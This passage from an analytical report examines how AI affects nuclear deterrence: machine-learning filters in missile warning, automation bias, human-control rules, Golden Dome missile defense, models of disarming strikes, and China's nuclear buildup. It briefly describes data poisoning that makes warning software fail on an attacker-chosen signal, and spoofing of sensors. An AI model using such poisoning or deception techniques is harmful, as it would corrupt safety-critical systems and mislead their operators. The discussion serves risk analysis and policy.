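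This is a good argument against expecting a sudden, full-scale nuclear attack. It is weaker against Acton's argument, which mostly concerns smaller steps that each side might misread. The safer alternatives that Kroenig and Massa suggest include dispersing missiles and raising alert levels, which Acton fears an opponent could mistake for preparations to attack. Kroenig and Massa accept that such measures could plausibly raise the risk of an accidental detonation. They also agree that Russia, whose nuclear forces could survive an attack, can credibly threaten a limited nuclear strike.

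Kroenig and Massa's historical evidence has a similar limit. American bombers that could carry nuclear weapons flew conventional missions in the Korean War, and India used nuclear-capable Mirage aircraft against Pakistani forces in 1999, without causing nuclear escalation. These cases mainly show that countries can tolerate being attacked with dual-use weapons. The 1991 Gulf War is closer to an incidental attack because American bombing devastated Iraq's command system. Saddam Hussein did not use chemical weapons, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and Kroenig and Massa acknowledge that there is no comparable case of an attack that blinded a nuclear-armed country's command system.

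Kroenig and Massa also argue that dual-use systems can deter attacks. If China mixes nuclear and conventional missiles, an attacker planning to disarm it has more targets to destroy. An enemy might also leave a dual-use system alone for fear of nuclear escalation. The argument about targets holds for missiles but not for command systems, because one satellite that does both jobs gives an attacker fewer targets than two separate satellites would.

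Fear of escalation can protect a dual-use system only if attackers believe the danger is real. Kroenig and Massa say such fear would protect these systems if the theory they criticize were correct, but they advise the United States that it can target opponents' dual-use systems without undue risk. If American planners accepted that advice, the protection would be much weaker. Ukraine attacked the radars at Armavir and Orsk despite the danger, so the protection is unreliable in any case.

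Zhao and Li accept that the danger is real and growing, but think Chinese policy makes it less serious than many foreigners believe. China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and almost all Chinese experts trust that promise. Only the top leaders, probably acting as a group, can order nuclear use. Chinese commanders tend to avoid bold action without clear instructions, so a local commander under attack would be unlikely to fire without orders.

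These policies make a rash Chinese launch less likely, but they could become less reassuring if China planned to launch under attack. An American strike on dual-use Chinese radars could then make leaders in Beijing fear losing their missiles unless they fired them soon. The policies also do little about misinterpreted warning or the damage-limitation window when China attacks American satellites, because Washington would then be deciding whether to use nuclear weapons first.

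## AI inside early warning and nuclear command

Governments can also weaken or strengthen their own NC3 by adding AI to it. Much of NC3 has run automatically since the 1960s, mostly on fixed rules engineers wrote. The AI discussed here is machine learning, which instead finds patterns in example data. Its reliability depends on how closely those examples resemble the data it receives in use.

| Task | What goes in | What comes out | How it could fail | Status in the United States |
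|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting launches | Heat and motion data from satellites | Labels for likely missiles and likely false tracks | Labels a real missile false, or the reverse | Software developed, use planned for 2025 |
| Merging sensor data | Satellite, radar and intelligence data | One picture of threats, with confidence scores | One bad source distorts the whole picture | Pentagon sought bids in September 2026 |
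| Presenting options | Intelligence, war plans, state of the forces | Summaries and possible responses | Omits a good option or states a guess as fact | General intention, few details |
| Routing messages | Condition of radio, cable and satellite links | A route for each order | Picks a broken or compromised link | Speculative |
| Maintenance | Fault and repair records | Predictions of which parts will fail | Misses a fault that stops a missile from launching | Air Force request in August 2026 |
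| Cyber defense | Records of network activity | Alerts or automatic blocking | Misses an intruder or blocks a genuine order | Work under way in 2026 |

### What the United States has built and what it wants

The best-documented project is a filter for America's infrared warning satellites. Reim's *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* reports that these satellites produce about 1,200 false alarms for each real missile launch. More sensitive sensors pick up even more false tracks. The filter compares an object's speed, shape and altitude with those of known missiles, flags tracks that look false, and leaves the decision to an operator, C4ISRNET reported in January 2024. If it removes 80 percent of the false tracks, about 240 remain for each real launch.

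The project had a budget of $5.4 million. Space Systems Command, which buys equipment for the US Space Force, scheduled the filter for acceptance in early 2025, but the Space Force does not appear to have announced whether it entered service.

A new ground system called FORGE merges data from several generations of warning satellites. A warning squadron in Colorado accepted FORGE's data-processing software in September 2025, according to Space Operations Command. Sodders, in *Sense, Make Sense, Win*, expects FORGE to support the main missile-warning squadron by early 2027 and eventually to take in radar data as well. Sodders does not describe FORGE as an AI system.

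Using AI for this kind of merging is still a plan. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, asked companies for software that could combine video, satellite images, radar data and classified intelligence reports. The request, titled *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, requires results within five seconds of the data arriving. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) describes the project as a missile defense tool, so it may never feed nuclear command directly.

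The United States guards against false alarms by waiting for infrared satellites and radar to agree. Merging their data could weaken this safeguard. If each had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of being wrong at a given moment, both would be wrong at once one time in a million. If one program processed both streams and had a one-in-10,000 chance of an error affecting both, a false agreement would be about 100 times more likely.

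There is less evidence about the other uses. General Anthony Cotton, the head of US Strategic Command, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making", with humans keeping authority. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, say that nuclear uses have lower priority at the Pentagon than planning and intelligence analysis, but that work on AI for NC3 cybersecurity continues. For maintenance, the Air Force wants one AI interface to Minuteman III missile data now spread across about 60 systems, according to TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI*.

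### Evidence from other countries

Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its NC3. That claim is hard to reconcile with the satellite filter, or with Cotton's statement, which Shanahan also quotes. The disagreement may be about what counts as direct use. By mid-2026, the cybersecurity work had made Shanahan's claim out of date for the United States.

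There is too little public evidence to say what the other nuclear-armed states have installed. The Soviet Perimeter system, built to pass on a launch order if leaders had died, was automated but did not use AI. Horowitz points to Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear torpedoes and bombers, which suggests that Russia may tolerate more automation than the United States but does not show that it uses AI to assess warnings.

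### Learning to recognize an attack that has never happened

No country has suffered a large nuclear missile attack, so software meant to recognize one has to learn mostly from simulations. Northrop Grumman, which is developing the satellite filter, trained it on real data. Such data can teach software to recognize a missile but not a nuclear attack, and it won't include missiles that an opponent has kept secret.

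Such gaps can make errors occur together. If the filter had an independent 1 percent chance of mislabeling each missile, it would almost never mislabel all ten in a small attack. But if all ten were of the same new type, it could mislabel them all.

Software can also be confidently wrong because attacks are much rarer in life than in its training data. Suppose a program learned from simulations in which half of all suspicious signals were attacks, and it reports 99 percent confidence that a new signal is one. The evidence then favors an attack by 99 to 1. If only one suspicious signal in 10,000 is really an attack, the correct probability is about 1 percent:

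(1 × 99) / (1 × 99 + 9,999) ≈ 0.01

If the same signal arrived in a severe crisis, when one suspicious signal in 100 might be an attack, the correct probability of an attack would be 50 percent. The right answer therefore depends on political judgment as well as the sensor. Agahi (2026) similarly argues in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that AI may be good at detecting a launch but lack the context to tell whether it is a threat.

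Years without a serious false alarm would be only limited evidence that a system rarely produces them. After ten such years, its operators could be 95 percent confident only that the average rate was below about three per decade. To show with the same confidence, from the operating record alone, that the rate was below one per century, they would need about 300 years without a serious false alarm.

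### False alarms, missed attacks and lost trust

A false alarm could cause a country to launch nuclear weapons when nobody has attacked it, and a missed attack could prevent it from retaliating. Suppose a country has 200 warheads in silos and 60 on submarines at sea, and an attack would destroy 90 percent of those in silos. The country could fire all 260 if it launched under attack. If its software missed the attack, it would have 80 left. A country that planned to wait out the attack would have 80 left whether or not its software detected the attack.

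Loss of trust in warnings or orders can also prevent retaliation. After several false alarms, officers might dismiss a genuine warning, or missile crews might doubt a valid order. Software set to react to weaker evidence will miss fewer attacks but raise more false alarms. Reducing both requires better sensors, data or software.

An opponent could try to cause any of these failures. It could disguise a missile's heat signature, or send false signals until operators stopped trusting their screens. It could also tamper with the training data (data poisoning) so that the software fails only when it encounters a signal the attacker has chosen. A country planning a disarming strike would usually want the victim's warning system to raise no alarm, because a false one might trigger the launch it hoped to prevent. Horowitz warns that third parties might also deceive warning systems. A third party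 that wanted two rivals to fight each other would prefer a false alarm.

### Petrov and VRYAN

On September 26, 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system, Oko, reported five incoming American missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the false alarm. Petrov later said he had expected a real American first strike to involve far more missiles and had not fully trusted the new system.

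Horowitz says nuclear war could easily have resulted if Petrov had trusted the machine. That may be too strong, since his superiors would also have had to believe the warning, and Soviet radars would not have confirmed it. Still, Petrov spared them a decision under extreme time pressure in a very tense year. He could do this because he knew something about how wars start that Oko could not take into account.

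Project RYaN (also known as VRYAN) was a KGB program to detect preparations for a surprise nuclear attack. It included a computer model that estimated the danger of an American first strike by comparing Soviet and American power. According to a 1990 review by the U.S. President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, the model used about 40,000 weighted pieces of military, political and economic data, which Soviet analysts had based on the factors they thought had decided World War II. The model set American power at 100, and its users considered a Soviet score of 60 safe. By 1984 the Soviet score had reportedly fallen to 45.

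The KGB could not check whether these weights predicted a nuclear attack, because one nuclear power had never attacked another with nuclear weapons. KGB officers abroad also had to file alarming reports, which made the program's data unreliable even without hacking. VRYAN was far simpler than modern AI, and no public evidence suggests that its score alone nearly caused a launch. But a score based on 40,000 items, or on the millions that modern software could use, can look more scientific than it is.

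### Why a better machine can make a worse team

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine too much and let it make judgments that people are better placed to make. Horowitz cites experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people monitored a system with or without a very reliable but imperfect computer aid. People without the aid did better than those with it, who missed events it had not flagged and followed its bad advice even when perfectly reliable instruments contradicted it. In the 2003 Iraq War, American forces fired on friendly aircraft partly because of misplaced confidence in the Patriot air-defense system's ability to tell friend from foe.

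A nuclear warning system that makes fewer errors can still lead to more mistakes if officers trust it more and catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose an old system produces ten serious false warnings a decade and officers catch 99 percent of them. On average, 0.1 get through each decade. A new system produces only two, but officers trust it more and catch only 90 percent, so an average of 0.2 get through, twice as many as before.

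Training can counter this, for example by showing officers cases in which the software was wrong. Horowitz also argues that militaries want their weapons to work, test them heavily, and don't like giving up control. These are good reasons to doubt that a government would hand early warning over to a machine, but they are less reassuring about officers who keep their formal authority and gradually stop questioning the software's output.

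### What AI could improve

Faster recognition of a launch could give leaders more time to think. Suppose an incoming missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, assessing the warning takes 8, and sending and carrying out a launch order takes 10. Leaders then have 12 minutes to decide. Cutting the assessment to 4 minutes would give them 16. The benefit disappears if the military uses the saved time to launch sooner.

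AI could also catch false alarms. Agahi suggests using it to compare a suspected launch's infrared signature with those of known missiles, and to look for unusual sensor readings that point to broken equipment. Such software might find a fault like the failed computer chip that caused the 1980 American false alarm.

The case for using AI is stronger in cyber defense than in judging whether a nuclear attack is under way. Networks produce large amounts of data every day, so defenders can test the software against real traffic and staged intrusions. If the software finds intruders before they can cut a link, a launch order is more likely to get through. A mistaken alert usually takes up some of an analyst's time. Automatic blocking is riskier because it could stop a genuine order.

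### Horowitz's theory of trust

Both the fears and the hopes could prove right at different times, according to Horowitz's theory. It divides the adoption of a technology into three periods:

- **Automation bias:** People trust the technology more than its performance justifies. They may install it too early or fail to notice its errors.
- **Trust gap:** The technology has improved, but disappointment or accidents have made people trust it too little. They may reject software that could have exposed a false alarm.
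- **Calibration:** Experience has brought trust into line with performance.

Horowitz's example of a trust gap is Union generals in the American Civil War who preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles even after better breech-loading and repeating rifles became available. A small trust gap may be useful in nuclear warning, because officers who doubt a good system are more likely to catch its rare mistakes.

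The theory also predicts that the countries most afraid of losing their leaders or weapons in a sudden attack will take the most risks. Their governments may accept unreliable AI for the sake of speed, while a government confident in its second strike has little reason to do so. Horowitz names North Korea and Pakistan as countries that might be tempted to automate. Authoritarian leaders may also want automation because it could reduce their dependence on soldiers who might disobey.

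If this is right, surveillance and cyber threats to a country's second strike could lead it to adopt AI that makes an accidental launch more likely. An opponent that got better at tracking that country's launchers would then also increase its own risk of being hit by mistake.

Horowitz acknowledges that there is too little evidence to test the theory. The United States has the best-documented AI projects even though it is confident in its second strike. This doesn't refute the theory, because the United States publishes more than other countries do and the theory concerns only dangerous uses. The satellite filter is a fairly cautious use because it leaves the decision to an operator. A better test would be whether vulnerable states give software more authority, but they would probably keep that secret.

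The three periods may not come in order. Routine false tracks give operators daily feedback about a filter, so they can learn how far to trust it on that task, but they get no such feedback about how it would perform in a nuclear attack. They could carry that trust over to detecting a real attack, and automation bias could then last indefinitely.

### What human control means

Engineers distinguish between a human "in the loop", who must approve an action before it happens, and a human "on the loop", who supervises and can intervene. The Defense Innovation Unit wants its threat-tracking software to support both arrangements and full automation.

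American commitments also vary in which steps they cover. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decisions on nuclear use. Congress's defense act for fiscal 2025 is narrower. The Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* quotes the act's statement that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". The act also protects the validation of messages from commanders, which would matter if AI were used to route orders. A system could satisfy the rule on execution even if software had produced most of the information behind the decision.

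Suppose one program filters sensor data, a second merges the results, a third summarizes them, and a fourth drafts options. If each is right 98 percent of the time and their errors are independent, all four are right about 92 percent of the time. A president still chooses among the options, but an error in the first program may have shaped all of them.

Human advisers also make mistakes and shape decisions, but a president can question them. Shanahan worries that leaders may not even know AI was involved, because it may have entered through a system outside NC3, such as image-recognition software or a language model that an analyst used for a report. Agahi cites a conventional example from the 2026 war against Iran, in which the US military used AI to help identify targets. On February 28, a strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed over 150 people. Agahi presents the strike as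 a warning about trusting AI-generated assessments without checking the underlying intelligence.

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that human launch authority needs operational safeguards to be meaningful. As one safeguard, Shanahan proposes requiring officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. The Defense Innovation Unit's request that software show its reasoning and the origin of its data could help too. Leaders would also benefit from a second warning channel that does not pass through the same software.

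All of these safeguards take time. A president with a day to decide could ask analysts to redo an assessment without AI. Under a policy of launching under attack, the president might have only a few minutes, enough to accept or reject the warning but probably not to find out how the software produced it.

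## Whether the separate threats add up to a disarming strike

An attacker that only partly succeeds at tracking nuclear forces, disrupting command and intercepting missiles might still combine these into a disarming strike, one that leaves the victim unable to do unacceptable damage in return.

### What missile defense adds to a first strike

Missile defense alone works poorly against a large attack. Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that a defense might have to track hundreds of missiles moving at 20 times the speed of sound and destroy them in less than 30 minutes. American defenses would probably stop a single intercontinental missile, but their success rate would fall sharply against a barrage. Attackers can also add decoys, which often cost much less than extra interceptors.

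A first strike makes missile defense easier because only the surviving warheads are left to intercept. A system that can stop 20 warheads would hardly matter if a country fired 500, but it could stop them all if the country had only 15 left. The survivors might also arrive a few at a time, since damaged communications make it hard to coordinate a barrage. A Chinese paper summarized by the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS 2009) argued that American interceptors, combined with a massive first strike by a much larger arsenal, could make China's leaders doubt their ability to retaliate.

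AI could help predict a missile's path, tell warheads from decoys and perhaps design lighter interceptors. But software needs data to recognize decoys, and Winter-Levy points out that rivals can hide their decoys or make them behave differently in tests the United States is likely to watch. A country could also bypass missile defenses with a weapon like Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia is developing and that could attack a port from the sea.

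### Golden Dome in late 2026

President Trump ordered the national missile defense system now called Golden Dome in January 2025. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reports that the Pentagon wants a first working capability by the summer of 2028 and the complete system in 2035. According to Aviation Week's *Key Focus For First Golden Dome Rollout*, the first phase focuses on deterring an attack meant to kill American leaders and a limited attack by a rogue state. Neither aim requires stopping Russian or Chinese retaliation, and protecting American leaders would strengthen the country's own second strike. But rivals still have to plan for what the complete system might do.

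The most contentious part of Golden Dome is the space-based interceptors. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) describes them as satellites that ram ballistic missiles while the missiles' engines are still burning. This would destroy a missile before it could release warheads or decoys. The constellation did not yet exist in September 2026, when Scoles described the plans in *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*.

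SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* explains why space-based interceptors are expensive. They have only three to five minutes to reach a missile, so they must orbit 300 to 500 kilometers up, where air resistance limits them to about five years of service. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) assumed 7,800 satellites at $22 million each, with nearly 1,600 replacements a year. The first set would cost about $172 billion, and the total over 20 years would be about $720 billion.

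CBO estimated the cost of the whole Golden Dome system at $1.2 trillion, while the program's director, General Michael Guetlein, has put it at $185 billion. The two estimates may cover different systems. PBS's *Trump's 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026) quotes CBO describing its design as "one illustrative approach". Even that design would probably fail to stop an all-out attack, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Golden Dome Shield to Cost $1.2 Trillion, Watchdog Says* (2026).

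Satellites circle the Earth, so only a small fraction are near a launch site at any moment. By a rough calculation, if 7,800 interceptors were spread evenly and each could reach a missile within 800 kilometers, about 31 would be in range of a given site. If two were assigned to each missile, they could engage 15 missiles launched together. A field of 100 silos could overwhelm them, but a handful of surviving mobile launchers might not.

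The program's funding is also uncertain. Congress has provided nearly $25 billion, and the deputy director told a conference in November 2026 that the program had committed all its money. DefenseScoop reports that the Pentagon asked for $398 million in ordinary funds and $17.1 billion in one-time spending for 2027. Senate appropriators objected to relying on one-time money and proposed about $9.8 billion in ordinary funds. Guetlein had warned in August that the lack of agreement on funding put the program at risk.

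### Three arsenals

The formula R = N × s × c × p shows how partial gains combine. Take three hypothetical arsenals of 50, 500 and 1,500 warheads. At first, 20 percent of the small arsenal, 30 percent of the medium and 40 percent of the large would survive a first strike. Launch orders would reach 90 percent of the surviving warheads, and the attacker has no missile defense.

The attacker can then make three improvements. Better tracking lets it destroy 80 percent of the warheads that would have survived. Command disruption cuts c, the chance that an order gets through, from 0.9 to 0.45. Missile defense stops up to 20 warheads. The table gives R, the expected number of warheads that reach their targets.

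| Attacker's improvements | Small (50) | Medium (500) | Large (1,500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 135 | 540 |
| Command disruption | 5 | 68 | 270 |
| Better tracking | 2 | 27 | 108 |
| Missile defense | 0 | 115 | 520 |
| Tracking and command disruption | 1 | 14 | 54 |
| Tracking and missile defense | 0 | 7 | 88 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 34 |

For the small arsenal, p matters most, because a modest missile defense could stop everything that survived. For the medium arsenal, s matters most, because better tracking removes the most warheads and also makes the defense far more effective. With fewer warheads to stop, the same 20 interceptions lower p to 0.26 instead of 0.85. The large arsenal is protected mainly by N. With the other two improvements in place, tracking would have to destroy about 93 percent of the warheads that would otherwise survive, instead of 80 percent, before the defense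 could stop the rest.

The table treats averages as certain, so its zero for the medium arsenal understates the risk to the attacker. If command fails all at once or not at all, there is a 45 percent chance that all 30 surviving warheads receive their orders, and ten would then get past the defense. Missing one submarine could be worse, since Winter-Levy says a single boat may carry as many as 200 warheads.

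Some forces can also retaliate without a new order. British submarines carry a sealed "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. It may contain an instruction to fire.

### How certain retaliation has to be

*Living with Uncertainty* (Wu, 2020) used a simplified model of a nuclear exchange to estimate whether China could have retaliated against the Soviet Union in 1984 and the United States in 2000 and 2010. It found China's ability to retaliate "far from assured" and concluded that China's standard for effective deterrence is very low. Wu's *Certainty of Uncertainty* calls the underlying idea "first strike uncertainty". China tries to keep an opponent from being confident that a disarming strike would completely succeed, but the uncertainty has to be high enough to deter.

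Even a weak force can create a lot of uncertainty. If a country has 20 single-warhead missiles and each has an independent 10 percent chance of surviving and reaching its target, two arrive on average, and the chance that at least one arrives is 88 percent.

Nobody attacked China in the years that Wu modeled, but this is limited evidence that uncertain retaliation deters, because China's two opponents may not have wanted to attack anyway. Wu's latest case is from 2010, before modern AI. In *Hope Springs Eternal*, Milne (2017) later calculated that the United States and China were vulnerable to each other, though the United States might still reduce its losses under some conditions.

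Specialists disagree about whether reducing losses is worth much. Many academics think the number of surviving warheads hardly matters if even a tenth of a large arsenal gets through. Supporters of damage limitation, which has long been American policy, see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. In the table, tracking and missile defense cut the medium arsenal's retaliation from 135 warheads to 7. That reduction would not tempt a government at peace to strike first, but it might tempt one that believed nuclear war was coming anyway.

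### The case that AI could make attack cheaper than survival

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a country with a large lead in AI could build what it needs for a disarming strike. It would have to prevent its adversary from launching on warning, destroy the adversary's submarines, mobile launchers and silos, intercept any surviving missiles, and overcome its own leaders' reluctance to use nuclear weapons. Pimpale thinks cost, rather than physical limits, has kept this out of reach.

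The argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, meaning how much one side must spend to cancel what the other side adds. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, a country can preserve its ability to retaliate by building more missiles, for less than the attacker spends to stop them. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the missile's price stayed the same, the attacker could stop new missiles for less than they cost to build.

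Pimpale expects these savings because so much aerospace work is intellectual. Research and development accounts for 28 to 48 percent of spending at two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, and administration and sales account for another 21 to 22 percent. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand dollars. Most of the difference pays for development and testing, because those costs are spread over few sales.

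With such savings, the leading country could afford radar and laser satellites to search the oceans, underwater drones to follow submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. Missiles fired from submarines on low paths could cover 2,000 kilometers in ten minutes, leaving little time to launch on warning. More accurate warheads could be less powerful, and Pimpale suggests a strike might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions.

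The numbers are less convincing than the general idea. Cutting an interceptor's price from $10 million to $100,000 is a hundredfold reduction, but Pimpale forecasts only about a tenfold one, which would bring the price to $1 million, the same as the missile's. The attacker would still have to spend more than the defender if it needed two interceptors for each missile, or if the defender used AI to make its missiles cheaper.

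Even a tenfold cost reduction would be hard to reach. If AI made all research, development, administration and sales free at the two launch companies, their costs would still be 31 to 51 percent of what they are now. Most of the remaining spending on materials, technicians and production engineering would also have to disappear. Pimpale argues that AI would make suppliers' parts cheaper too, which is plausible but requires the savings to spread through the whole supply chain. *Golden Dome costs driven by interceptors, not launch, analysts say* (Albon, 2025) supports Pimpale's case. It reports that interceptors are the main expense, so cheaper design and production would lower the largest part of the bill.

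Orbital interceptors have a further disadvantage because, in the rough calculation above, only about one satellite in 250 is in range of a given launch site. Putting one more interceptor in range would therefore take another 250 satellites, costing $5.5 billion at CBO's price or $550 million at a tenth of that price. A defender that could add a missile at the same site for less could offset the extra interceptor at a lower cost than the attacker's. The disadvantage is much smaller if only a few scattered missiles survive, and a rich attacker can afford to spend more per missile than a country like North Korea.

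Even at lower cost, drones would have trouble communicating under water, and small warheads could not cover the wide area in which a mobile launcher might be hiding. The attacker would need either much better tracking of launchers or the large explosions that Pimpale hopes to avoid.

The mid-2030s date is a forecast of when AI could cut costs, not of when the systems would be built. It is based on how quickly AI's abilities have improved across different fields. Even with the world's largest military budget behind it, Golden Dome is due to be finished ten years after Trump ordered it. AI could shorten the design work, but the attacker would still have to build factories, launch satellites and test drones at sea. A disarming capability against Russia by the mid-2030s therefore looks unlikely, though one against a small arsenal is more plausible.

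### Why a leader might not trust the plan

Winter-Levy and Lalwani put most weight on the need for an attacker to deal with silos, launchers, submarines and command posts all at once, with little warning and no full rehearsal. Testing one part on the real target could look like the start of the attack. The parts also take different amounts of time, since finding submarines may take weeks while a missile strike takes minutes.

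Lalwani imagines someone telling the president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to believe that the system had identified every decoy, then fire hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons on that basis. Suppose the system gives a 99 percent chance of success, but the president thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that it has an unnoticed flaw that would make the strike fail. By the president's estimate, the overall chance of success is then about 89 percent. Even if the system gave a 100 percent chance, that estimate would rise only to 90 percent.

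Lalwani also cites Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, who argues that militaries could use AI to plan deceptions good enough to offset improvements in surveillance. For instance, a defender could choose routes that are hard to predict by using the same kind of software that an attacker would use to predict a launcher's route. If ten real launchers and 90 convincing dummies drove into a tunnel network and came out in a new order, an attacker that had already identified the real ones would have to identify them again or hit all 100.

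Geist thinks some of these problems may be computationally intractable, meaning that the computing they require grows too quickly with their size for even very advanced AI to solve them. Winter-Levy is less sure. Computers often find good approximate answers to problems they cannot solve exactly. An approximate answer might be enough for an ordinary air campaign, but it is much less likely to be enough for a strike in which missing ten warheads would be unacceptable.

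Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, write that nuclear weapons are fairly simple machines that are not connected to networks, so nobody can hack them directly. They consider the systems that transmit launch orders more exposed. They also write that a desperate country might threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile on its own territory and rely on nuclear winter, a collapse of the climate after many nuclear explosions, to harm the attacker. Missile defense would be useless against that threat, but the threat's credibility is doubtful because the country would also destroy itself.

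### Whether progress could outrun countermeasures

Most of these objections assume that the defender has time to respond. In a fast takeoff, AI would go from below human ability to far above it within weeks or months. Winter-Levy says the outcome would depend on whether the leading country turned AI progress into military advantage faster than its rivals adapted. If it did, a window of vulnerability would open. Such a window can also open without a fast takeoff when a government responds slowly, as the Soviet Union did when it took years to respond to American submarine tracking.

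A sudden jump in AI capabilities would improve some parts of a strike sooner than others. Better software for analyzing satellite images or sonar recordings could arrive quickly, as could new cyberattacks, and rivals might not notice either. An orbital missile defense would take years to build, and everyone would see it. A fast takeoff would therefore probably improve tracking and command disruption before it much improved missile defense. With those first two improvements, the table shows only one warhead arriving from the small arsenal, compared with 14 from the medium one and 54 from the large one, so small nuclear powers have the most to fear from a surprise.

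Many countermeasures are also quick. A country can send more submarines to sea or disperse its launchers within days, if it knows it needs to. Meanwhile, the attacker would have to test the new system, rewrite its war plans and persuade its leaders, and the opportunity might pass before it was ready. Winter-Levy says nobody can know how long these political and institutional delays would last. These delays are probably the main protection in a very fast takeoff, and would be weakest in a country where one person could order the strike.

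### Evidence that a strike would work, and that leaders expect it to

Nobody has attempted a disarming strike on a nuclear power, so evidence that one would work comes from models and smaller conventional attacks. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* points to Israel's campaign against Iranian missiles in 2025 and Ukraine's drone attack on Russian bombers. Neither disarmed its target. Iran kept firing missiles, and Russia's other nuclear forces were untouched. The paper argues that China's nuclear forces are more vulnerable than its warhead count suggests, because China has focused on building silos.

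There is good evidence that governments want to escape mutual vulnerability, but little evidence that any would trust a disarming strike. Milne found in American and Soviet archives that neither side's officials ever agreed that the nuclear balance would last, although the technology for a durable balance existed by the mid-1960s. Both sides kept looking for a way out through new weapons or strategies. Yet neither attacked, even when the US Navy was confident that it could follow Soviet submarines. The United States also held back while it was the only country with nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy attributes this partly to leaders' doubts that the public would accept a preemptive strike, so a future leader's restraint may not depend only on whether the strike would work.

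The evidence is most direct for fear on the defender's side, because officials and experts have expressed it. Glaser and Fetter (2016) quote the reaction of Chinese experts when the United States would not say whether it accepted mutual vulnerability: "something must be seriously wrong in the relationship." The fear could extend to AI itself. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that if states believe highly capable AI would let its owner dominate everyone else, they have a reason to go to war to stop a rival from getting it. This argument is theoretical, and no war has yet started for this reason.

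Such fear may rest on estimates that nobody can check. ABS-CBN's *China now has the nuclear strength to hit back* describes a 2020 speech in which a former Chinese colonel cited unnamed American assessments that only one Chinese warhead would survive a first strike and reach the United States. The colonel said that China's changes over the previous 20 years had solved the problem.

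## How China has changed its nuclear forces and doctrine

China is the best available case for testing whether governments buy weapons because they fear losing their second-strike capability. For decades it kept a small, vulnerable arsenal. Since 2019 it has more than doubled its number of warheads, and many Chinese officials and analysts say American weapons threaten its ability to retaliate.

### A small force that would ride out an attack

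When China tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964, it promised never to use nuclear weapons first. It stored its warheads apart from its missiles and planned to absorb a nuclear attack, then retaliate with whatever survived. *Assuring Assured Retaliation* (Cunningham and Fravel, 2015) calls this strategy assured retaliation. Because the strategy requires only a second strike, China did not need to match the American or Soviet arsenals.

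China's leaders thought a few nuclear weapons would be enough. In 1958 Mao Zedong told the Soviet ambassador that four hydrogen bombs could completely destroy a country like West Germany, according to Zhang (2026) in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, a study of Chinese-language sources. Zhang says the leaders considered their 1980s force sufficient once it could hit Soviet cities. They then stopped building weapons and producing fissile material, the plutonium and highly enriched uranium that warheads need. The force had almost no ability to retaliate against the United States, which by then was close to being an ally.

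China tolerated its vulnerability to a first strike for more than three decades. *China's Search for Assured Retaliation* attributes this to senior leaders' beliefs about deterrence and to political and organizational constraints on new doctrine. A country can therefore face a real threat to its second-strike capability and do little about it.

Cunningham and Fravel (2016), in *Why China Won't Abandon Its Nuclear Strategy of Assured Retaliation*, found that Chinese analysts worried about advances in American strategic weapons. They predicted that China would expand its arsenal only modestly, which turned out to be wrong.

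### What Chinese officials and analysts fear

China's most prominent long-standing fear is missile defense, because interceptors might stop the few missiles that survived a first strike. Chinese experts also worry about conventional precision weapons. In 2020, after a treaty banning American and Russian land-based intermediate-range missiles had collapsed, China's Foreign Ministry warned that new American missiles in Asia could threaten the survival of China's nuclear forces.

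Better surveillance would make all of these weapons more effective. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) describes Chinese efforts to make nuclear forces harder to detect. The Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, also trains for what it calls survival protection. For example, launcher drivers learn to fire the missile, presumably in case the rest of the crew is killed. The Pentagon acknowledged in 2022 that China was concerned about American cyberweapons and surveillance from space.

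*The Dynamics of an Entangled Security Dilemma* (Fravel, Hiim and Trøan, 2023) examines Chinese-language debates and finds that strategists increasingly believe American non-nuclear weapons threaten China's nuclear forces. They also increasingly fear that the United States would use a few nuclear weapons in a regional war. China's conventional forces have become stronger, and the United States has developed lower-yield warheads that might look more usable to a side that was losing.

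American policy gives these fears some basis. Talmadge (2019) writes that even the Obama administration avoided describing the relationship with China as one of mutual vulnerability. AI could worsen several of the threats, for instance by speeding up the search for mobile launchers, but none of them depends on AI.

### What China has built

The figures below come mainly from Kristensen and his colleagues at the Federation of American Scientists and from the U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025).

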